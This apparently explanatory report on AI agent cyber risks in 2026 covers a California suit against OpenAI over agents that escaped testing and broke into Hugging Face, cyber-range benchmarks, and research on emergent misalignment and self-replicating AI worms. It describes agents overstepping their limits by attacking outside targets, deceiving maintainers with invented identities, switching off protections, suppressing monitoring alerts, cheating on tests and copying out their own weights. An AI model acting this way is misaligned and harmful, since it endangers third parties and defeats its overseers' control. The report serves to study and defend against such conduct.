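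Bonta is suing OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that it allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims public nuisance, which means conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. On this claim, he argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

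He wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company return money it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 per violation. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and leaves room to add 100 others.

The penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 recorded actions, each would owe $44 million. Counting every customer who relied on a misleading statement could produce a far larger sum. Unless the court defined violations very broadly, the fines would probably matter less to OpenAI than the orders to change its testing.

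OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 attacks on other companies. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been small, but the public can't tell, and Bonta complains that OpenAI has not given enough detail about dozens of them.

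*California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Bonta's argument that the attack "was entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own report gives this argument considerable support. OpenAI's agents had escaped in May, taken over the package service in June and caused an outage in early July, and one had already used a leaked Hugging Face key. But the flaws that let the agents out in July were new, and OpenAI had fixed the ones it knew about. It is easier to show that OpenAI should have expected another escape than that it should have expected an attack on Hugging Face.

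The claim that OpenAI acted knowingly looks harder to prove, because the leaders who approved the restart apparently didn't have all the information. Much may depend on what the team that saw the message board in May told others. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites an October disclosure in which OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

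Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over an industry-wide problem. He listed steps the company had taken since July, including publishing the technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. Common industry practice may help OpenAI argue that it behaved reasonably, but it does not rebut the claim that its public statements were misleading. No court had ruled on either claim when the suit became public, and coverage up to 17 November reports no further filings.

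### When a person gives the order

The law is simpler when an operator tells an agent to break into someone else's network. Under the 1991 ruling against Robert Morris, that operator would seem to have the intent a conviction requires, even if the agent chose its own methods and did more harm than the operator expected. The operators behind exploit_agent and JADEPUFFER would have trouble arguing that the software acted on its own.

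That reasoning is hard to apply to OpenAI. Some agents wrote that their access was unauthorized, but a program can't be prosecuted, and none of the published reports describes anyone at OpenAI intending them to enter Hugging Face. This may be why California relies on civil claims about business practices and public harm, which focus on how the company ran its tests.

Nobody has publicly identified the operator of exploit_agent, so a clear rule against what that person did has so far led to no known case. OpenAI, by contrast, came forward, cooperated with outside investigators and published much of the evidence that its opponents now cite. A large judgment against it might make the next laboratory slower to disclose an incident. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they kept a similar worry in mind when they drafted their report and negotiated its wording.

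In a case between these two, an operator gives an agent a lawful but open-ended job, and the agent breaks into somebody's network to do it. Suppose the water company asked an agent to find out why a supplier's deliveries were late, and the agent broke into the supplier's systems. Nobody at the water company would have intended the break-in. But after July 2026, a company that runs capable agents without limits or monitoring will find it harder to claim that it had no warning, so Bonta's argument about foreseeability may be stronger against the next defendant than against OpenAI.

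## What tests measure: attacks on request and attacks nobody asked for

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software on request, and also learned what they might do without being asked. Hacking ability and the tendency to attack unasked need separate tests, because a model can solve very hard hacking problems without ever touching a system outside its task. Ability determines how useful a narrow exploitation agent is to its operator, but the agent stays narrow only if it doesn't attack unasked.

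### One flaw at a time

The simplest tests give an agent a single flaw to work on. In *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects, the agent gets a description of a known vulnerability and the unpatched code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Such an input proves the flaw is real but often only crashes the program. *ExploitGym* (2026), the benchmark OpenAI was running in July, requires a working exploit. Its tasks cover ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. Testers can switch common defences on or off.

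According to *ExploitGym*, a higher score reflects more ability or more risk, and not necessarily a better or safer model. *ExploitGym* also estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks have no solution by the intended route. If so, an honest agent can't score much above 60% or 70%, and a higher score would be a sign of cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reported on 21 July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read what an agent did as well as count its correct answers.

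AISI's suite has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. No model could complete the expert tier before April 2025. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks a year later, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

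The best models still fail against harder targets. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs a benchmark called FrontierCyber, in which some tasks require finding an unknown flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard tasks and found several zero-days in widely used software in the process. Most of the medium and hard tasks remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top tier, "Elite".

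### How fast the tasks are growing

AISI estimates how long each of its narrow tasks would take a human expert. It then works out a model's "cyber time horizon", the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from slightly less than threefold to nearly sixfold.

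Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Growth from 16 minutes to eight hours is a factor of 30, which would take almost two years at the February rate. Mythos Preview appeared about half a year after Sonnet 4.5, far sooner than that rate predicts, even if Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat below the trend line. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

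AISI's horizons are uncertain partly because it timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks are long, and few human timings exist for those, so one or two unusual problems could shift the result a lot. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon, so the published horizons understate what an attacker using more tokens could achieve. The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates a similar 4.2 months from METR's separate software engineering tests.

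By spring 2026, the narrow suite could barely distinguish between the strongest models. It also tests skills separately, whereas an intruder has to combine them.

### Whole attacks on a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising and measuring attacks. AISI's first main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to solve, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range omits the initial break-in. AISI gives the agent up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and The Decoder reports that an attempt using all of them cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

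AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete solution, in April 2026. A newer version of the same model doubled the success rate within weeks and also solved Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment. The earlier version had got stuck on the range's office computers and never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure there was not evidence of whether it could sabotage a plant.

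| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average, never finished |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 steps on average, finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished 2 of 10 in the first report, 3 of 10 in a later one |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 3 of 10 |
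| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished all 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, the difference between 2 and 3 successes is noise, and even 3 against 6 could be partly luck. The change on Zero Energy, from never succeeding to succeeding every time, could not be. Zero Energy is the hardest range AISI has built. The institute spent five months designing it with the security company SpecterOps, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review it, and AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems (corporate, management and research), single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection on individual machines. Unlike the earlier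 ranges, Zero Energy contains no route that its designers planted for the agent to find.

The agents received one objective, to obtain the stored form of the research network's main administrator password, and no hints. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this behavior in any earlier range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

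Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, adds that the institute had raised its forecasts throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them. Forecasters who are repeatedly wrong in the same direction should probably make larger corrections.

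The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but that doesn't show it always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty. The difference between 78% and 100% would matter little to an attacker who can try again for another $168.

### What a range leaves out

A range has no one defending it. Zero Energy had software that blocks some attacks automatically, but no security staff or AI system watching for intruders and responding to them. The earlier ranges had no such software. AISI's published results don't penalize an agent for actions that would set off an alarm, and the criminal tools of 2026 were easy to notice. Storm-0940's 151,000 failed sign-ins would not have counted against it on a range. A company with security staff on duty around the clock would also have 15.4 hours to notice a run of median length.

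Zero Energy also differed from a real company in that it was small, had no real users, and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services. AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward. A setup error also let the agents reach protected internal services from the start. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise". The agents still had no login details, but they had skipped the work of getting through the outer machines, which may have been a substantial part of the difficulty.

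Some omissions make the models look weaker than they are. AISI used no human to steer the agents and thinks that better scaffolds or bigger budgets could improve the results. Many real networks are also less secure than Zero Energy. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks on their own. He was judging from the poor security the NCSC commonly sees, since nobody has run the experiment on real companies.

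AISI had also switched off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past these filters, steal privileged access or wait for a comparable model without them. Haigh expects such a model during 2027.

A more important limit for comparing the two designs is that these tests cover only the technical part of an attack. The Last Ones ends when the agent controls the network, and Zero Energy ends when it has one password. Both have a fixed target and a result that software can check. They cover nearly all of a narrow exploitation agent's job, but they don't test whether an agent could pick the organisation most worth attacking, decide what to do with the access or collect a ransom. JADEPUFFER's agent did the technical work well but failed at the ransom. A perfect score on Zero Energy is therefore good evidence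 about the narrow design but weak evidence about an agent with a broad malicious goal.

### Unrequested attacks on the live internet

AISI's staff found their own agents attacking third parties two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Within an hour, the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) in early August, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered the incident on 4 August.

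The institute had been comparing two ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

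That gives Mythos 5 a rate of about 21% of runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-hosting platform, offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had made. Later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity, so a fresh agent would probably start such an attack on its own less often than 21% of the time.

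The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target will later install. The agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project. It studied the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the change. After someone challenged the proposal in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

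The agent did all this to solve the range, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. But the institute had made the behaviour easier by leaving the internet open so that agents could download tools, and by switching off the cyber classifiers. A mistake in the instructions for some runs also led agents to believe that the task had no solution within its scope, much like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. That mistake can't be the whole cause, because in other runs agents attacked outside targets although they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

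According to OpenAI, the agents' instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits, but contained no rules about using the internet. A careful human tester would treat the listed networks as the only permitted targets. An agent might take the lack of internet rules as permission, though it is hard to see how that would cover inventing people to fool a volunteer.

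It is less clear whether the agent knew the volunteer was real. In a technical report quoted by Willison, AISI calls it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The agent had some reason for confusion, since its simulated network was connected to the real internet. Anthropic describes four incidents in its own cyber testing where the reason for confusion was even plainer. Claude's instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic then searched its test transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

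### The September simulations

To study the behaviour safely, AISI simulated the situation and tested GPT-6 Astra in it before the model's release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on 28 September. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and Astra in 29.2%. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

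AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting Astra to a list of local systems. The model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so the missing rule from July explains at most some of the behaviour.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person answering those requests could have stopped some of the attacks, but an operator who leaves an agent running overnight with an automatic reply can't do that.

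AISI measured the 29.2% with the cyber classifiers switched off again and in a scenario built around a known failure, so it is not the chance that Astra will attack someone on an ordinary day. The model may also have noticed that the scenario was fake, which AISI considers the main limitation. That could bias the result in either direction, since a model might behave better if it suspects a test or worse if it believes nobody can get hurt.

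OpenAI reports an apparently opposite result from its own tests. In realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or misaligned actions, such as getting around security controls. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better than its predecessor on everyday work and worse when a hard hacking task gives it a reason to attack. The hacking test is more relevant to an exploitation agent, and it comes from an organization that doesn't sell the model.

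### Office tasks

The agents in the AISI tests were assigned to hack. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes agents given ordinary office jobs at a simulated company called MegaCorp. These agents ran on standard commercial models, and their instructions did not mention security or hacking.

In one experiment, a lead agent sent an analyst agent to fetch a document from the company's internal wiki. When the analyst was denied access, the lead agent pressed it to get the document anyway. The analyst then studied the wiki's source code, found a secret key there and used it to pose as an administrator. In another experiment, an agent had to download a file that turned out to be malware. When Windows' built-in protection blocked the download, the agent found an administrator's password in a local file, switched the protection off and finished the download.

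In a third experiment, two agents wrote social media posts from technical documents. A malicious user asked for a post that included login details, and scanning software blocked it. The reviewing agent objected at first, but the writing agent persuaded it that management had approved the content. They then hid the password in the text so that the scanner missed it. Irregular's summary that no one asked the agents to do such things fits this case poorly, because a user did ask for the login details, though the agents came up with the method themselves.

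Irregular blames features that companies choose because they make agents useful, including unrestricted tools, instructions to push past errors, and agents that reject each other's reports of failure. It writes that the behaviour occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but its summary gives no rates to compare with AISI's. Irregular also has a commercial interest in companies worrying about this. Its experiments do answer an objection to the AISI results, since these agents were not hackers and nobody had set them a near-impossible challenge. But the agents stayed inside the company's own network, and none of them attacked an outsider.

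### Whether narrow training keeps aims narrow

The unrequested attacks described so far all served a task. Another worry is that training a model to do one harmful thing might change its aims more generally. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6%. The researchers called this broadly harmful behaviour from narrow training emergent misalignment.

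Control experiments help to explain the misalignment. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, the same code produced almost no misalignment. The model seems to have learned more from what the code implied about an assistant that would give it to an unsuspecting user without warning than from the code itself. The researchers could also hide the misalignment behind a trigger phrase. A model trained to write insecure code only when the phrase appeared behaved normally without it and gave misaligned answers about half the time with it.

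Later work found the effect in other models and other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The version of the original study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. But in *The Devil in the Details* (2025), Dickson trained nine open models on insecure code and measured a rate of only 0.68%, up from 0.07% before the training. The size of the effect evidently depends heavily on the model and the data.

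In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why training a model to be harmful on one subject makes it harmful on others. They could make a model give bad advice on only one subject, but they had to penalise changes to its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, training produced general misalignment, which was the simpler and more stable solution. An operator who wants a model that is harmful in only one way may therefore have to take extra steps to stop the harm from spreading. Misalignment can be easy to reverse, though. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to realign a misaligned model.

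There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over to exploitation agents. Both exploit_agent and ARTEX run existing models through a scaffold, and no public account mentions training them on exploits, so the mechanism would not apply. A model trained to break into systems for a tester with permission resembles the security-class control, which stayed aligned. Most of the evidence also consists of answers to questions. Praising tyranny in conversation one time in five does not show that a model would pursue a plan over thousands of steps, and such inconsistency would make it bad at carrying out a secret plan.

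*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, is closer to the case of attacks nobody asked for. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with imaginary attackers and reason about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider misalignment, which fits the earlier result on insecure code written for a security class.

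OpenAI's research model had also earned rewards for cheating before it attacked Hugging Face, but its agents were trying to pass a test, so the incident is weak evidence for emergent misalignment. A more direct experiment would train one model on exploits carried out with the system owner's permission and another on the same exploits carried out without it, then put both on a cyber range with tempting targets outside their scope.

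## Experiments on AI agents that copy themselves to other machines

The agents that broke into Hugging Face depended on models that OpenAI was running, so OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what they were doing. Anthropic could likewise ban GTG-1002's accounts. If an agent copied itself to other people's machines, along with the model that does its reasoning, there might be no company able to shut it down this way. The copies could keep running even if the operator lost interest or went to prison. This would make the agent fundamentally different from an exploitation agent that stops when its operator stops. The difference has little to do with how broad the goal is, since an agent told only to break in, copy itself and repeat would have a very narrow one.

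### Testing the parts

Researchers first tested the skills needed for self-copying separately. AISI's *RepliBench*, a benchmark from April 2025, divides them into four abilities. An agent must obtain a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. It must also get money or computing power, set up a working copy on a new machine, and keep that copy running while people try to regain control. The 20 evaluations cover tasks such as opening a cloud account, and AISI simulated outside services where it could.

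Given ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations and on the hardest versions of 9. The models were good at ordering computing power and handling cryptocurrency. They failed financial services' identity checks and struggled to steal well-guarded model weights or build copies that kept running. Some claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, which makes ability harder to measure. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

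AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed in December 2025, with results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". A real agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing, and the models were weakest at the last steps, setting up copies and keeping access to the machines.

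The 60% figure covers separate, simplified tasks, so it is not the chance that a model could copy itself. AISI built the benchmark mainly to detect inability, because a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't copy itself. A model that can do all of them may still fail at the whole process. The identity checks also matter less than they seem, because an agent that can break into a computer doesn't have to rent one.

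### Hacking and copying in one test

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested hacking and self-replication together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026. Each run involved an agent and a target server whose website had one planted flaw. The researchers told the agent to break in and set up a working copy of a model and its scaffold on the server, then gave it no further help. A run succeeded if the copy answered a request.

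Four of the models were from Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download, and these copied their own weights. The researchers also tested six commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies don't release the models' weights, so the models copied the largest Qwen model instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
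|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 94% | 33% |

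Claude Opus 4 broke in on all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. On these easy targets, the commercial models of 2025 mostly lacked the engineering skill to move a very large file and get a model running on an unfamiliar machine. This fits AISI's finding about the last steps. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 had largely acquired that skill.

Leaving out refusals raises the success rates of some models substantially. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a copy in only 15% of all runs, and the largest Qwen model's rate falls from 19% to 7% when refusals are counted. The rates that leave out refusals are probably the better guide to what an attacker could do, because the Qwen models refused inconsistently and anyone with a downloadable model can retrain it to stop refusing.

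The copies could make further copies. Each step started from a successful copy and had a different target, and the largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time, before the researchers stopped it.

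A population of copies grows only if each one makes more than one working copy, on average, before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 19%, a copy would have to attack five or six suitable servers to replace itself, and at 6%, about 16. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could replace itself within a day if it could find enough suitable servers.

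### What the researchers made easy

Air and colleagues say that finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle in the real world, but their test skipped this step. The instructions named the target, and the server always had the processors and disk space that the copy needed. Each website had a single simple flaw and no firewall, limit on repeated requests or intrusion detection. The flaw gave access to login details for the whole server, which real websites rarely store where such a flaw would expose them. Agents would normally need further steps to get from a website to the server it runs on.

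Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes him as saying that the results might look far less scary in a company with even medium monitoring. He thought the study was probably the first to show a model exploiting flaws to copy itself to a new server. But he noted that malware has copied itself for decades, and that sending 100 gigabytes across a network after every break-in would be very noticeable.

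Air and colleagues anticipate the last point, arguing that companies that work with AI routinely move large models around and citing a median of 10 days for a business to detect an intruder. Each side seems right about a different kind of victim, since a transfer of that size would be strange at the water company but ordinary at an AI developer. The AI developer has suitable processors, but it is also more likely to notice somebody else using them, because they are expensive and usually busy.

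### A worm that borrows its victims' processors

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm in which most copies don't need a powerful machine. The worm used a downloadable model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and it installed the model on each captured machine that had one. Copies on weaker machines, including small internet-connected devices, sent their questions to the model on those machines and acted on its answers.

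The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for a week each time. On average it took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20, in chains of up to seven generations. It also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended, by reading the published notices. The ability to use new information in this way is its main advantage over a fixed program such as Morris's worm.

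Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, puts the overall success rate of a full attack at about 37%. The worm still reached 62% of the network, presumably because it had a week and could retry failed attacks.

Guan and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining AI threats are "no longer theoretical". That is fair for a laboratory, but they had planted common flaws across the network and deliberately did not teach the worm to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later paper on hidden attacks, treats the result as stronger evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. It adds that the worm might outlive its original attacker, although patching, isolating machines, cancelling stolen credentials and dividing a network into separate parts would still block its spread. The worm also needs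 at least one captured processor that its weaker copies can reach. If the water company has none, copies there would have to send their questions outside the network, and the company could block that traffic.

### Why an AI worm needs more than an ordinary one

A conventional worm is a small program that almost any infected computer can run. Morris's worm, for example, could use nearly every vulnerable machine it found as a base for further attacks. An AI agent needs a model for every decision, and the model needs a lot of memory and computing power. The largest Qwen model in the Palisade test takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take more than two and a half hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. It needs two Nvidia H100 processors to run, and the pair rents for $5 to $8 an hour. Few servers on the internet have similar hardware.

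This limit is getting weaker. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one older-generation processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and did better than the model more than four times its size. Air and colleagues think models this small could run on the best consumer graphics cards.

Copies can also get around the limit by leaving the model where it is. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that spread without a model of their own and send their requests to a commercial one. Such an agent could run on almost any computer, but the provider could cut it off unless it kept finding stolen model access. Bollinger and colleagues regard traffic to the few companies that host the strongest models as the most reliable place to detect an agent outside human control. A copy that carried its own weights would not produce that traffic. For now, a worm's designer has to choose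 between copies that can run almost anywhere and copies that don't depend on a model provider.

### Cheap television boxes

In a study published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic split a 26-billion-parameter Google model across 15 low-powered television boxes costing about $55 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens per second, so a 500-token reply would take over 20 minutes.

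In a second experiment, an agent had to spread across eight cloud computers set up to behave like such boxes. GLM-5.2, the downloadable model that Hugging Face's investigators had used on their attack logs, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each machine, and that model could not have repeated the process. None of the smaller models completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

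Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had told the agents to spread and left the targets open without a password. He said the experiment "was engineered to succeed" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The open targets are less artificial than he implies. *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, notes that some cheap boxes leave the factory with the same maintenance connection open, and that the real botnet Kimwolf has exploited such devices. His stronger point is that the experiment did not demonstrate its headline claim, because no small model spread by itself.

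Anthropic estimated from past progress that small models could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Even then, copies running on infected devices would have very little computing power. Kimwolf infected more than 2 million devices, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian news report. Centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate that a fleet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, with a combined power of at most about 40 H100s. That would be enough to run 20 copies of the largest Qwen model in the Palisade test. Preparing a model to run on a new set of devices would take 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model Anthropic considered and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one.

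According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned a few weeks earlier that AI might take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year. The study does not come close to showing that, and it did not demonstrate copying through commercial data centres, which would relieve the shortage of computing power. But a botnet needs hardly any reasoning to send spam or flood a website with traffic, so even a slow one could do harm.

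Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. Defenders may be able to remove infections at about the same rate. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that 92% of Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices, disappeared within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected networks. At a steady rate, that would halve the number of infections about every four days, roughly fast enough to stop the worm's growth but perhaps not to eliminate it, especially if it can adapt to what the providers do.

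### Released on purpose, or on its own initiative

In one of the two threat models that Air and colleagues distinguish, people release self-copying agents deliberately. Criminals and government hackers already use worms, and both would benefit from an agent that can study unfamiliar systems and survive attempts to remove it. Every model that completed the Palisade test is publicly available, and the scaffolds for the Qwen models are free. The operator supplies the motive and the first machine, and may make repairs as the agent spreads.

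In the other, an agent copies itself on its own initiative, and it faces several extra barriers:

- It needs a reason to copy itself and has to keep pursuing that aim. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by late 2025, and Air and colleagues think current systems may lack lasting motives of this kind.
- A commercial model would have to steal its own weights from a company that guards them, or else recreate them.
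- The strongest models may need specialised equipment and far more hardware than the Qwen models did.
- It would have to do all this without help and without its developer noticing, whereas a criminal's agent has no developer watching it.

AI agents may be more likely to try copying themselves than it seems. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in the comparison group. The situation was staged, but an agent with a long task might also copy itself to improve its chance of finishing, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test. An agent with a broad malicious goal would have the same reason to copy itself, and its instructions would do less to discourage it. A narrow exploitation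 agent would more often copy itself because someone told it to.

The other barriers depend on the size of capable models. A rogue agent that could not move its own weights might instead set up a smaller downloadable model to continue its work, or train one to imitate it. Either model would be less capable than the original agent and might not pursue the same goal for long.

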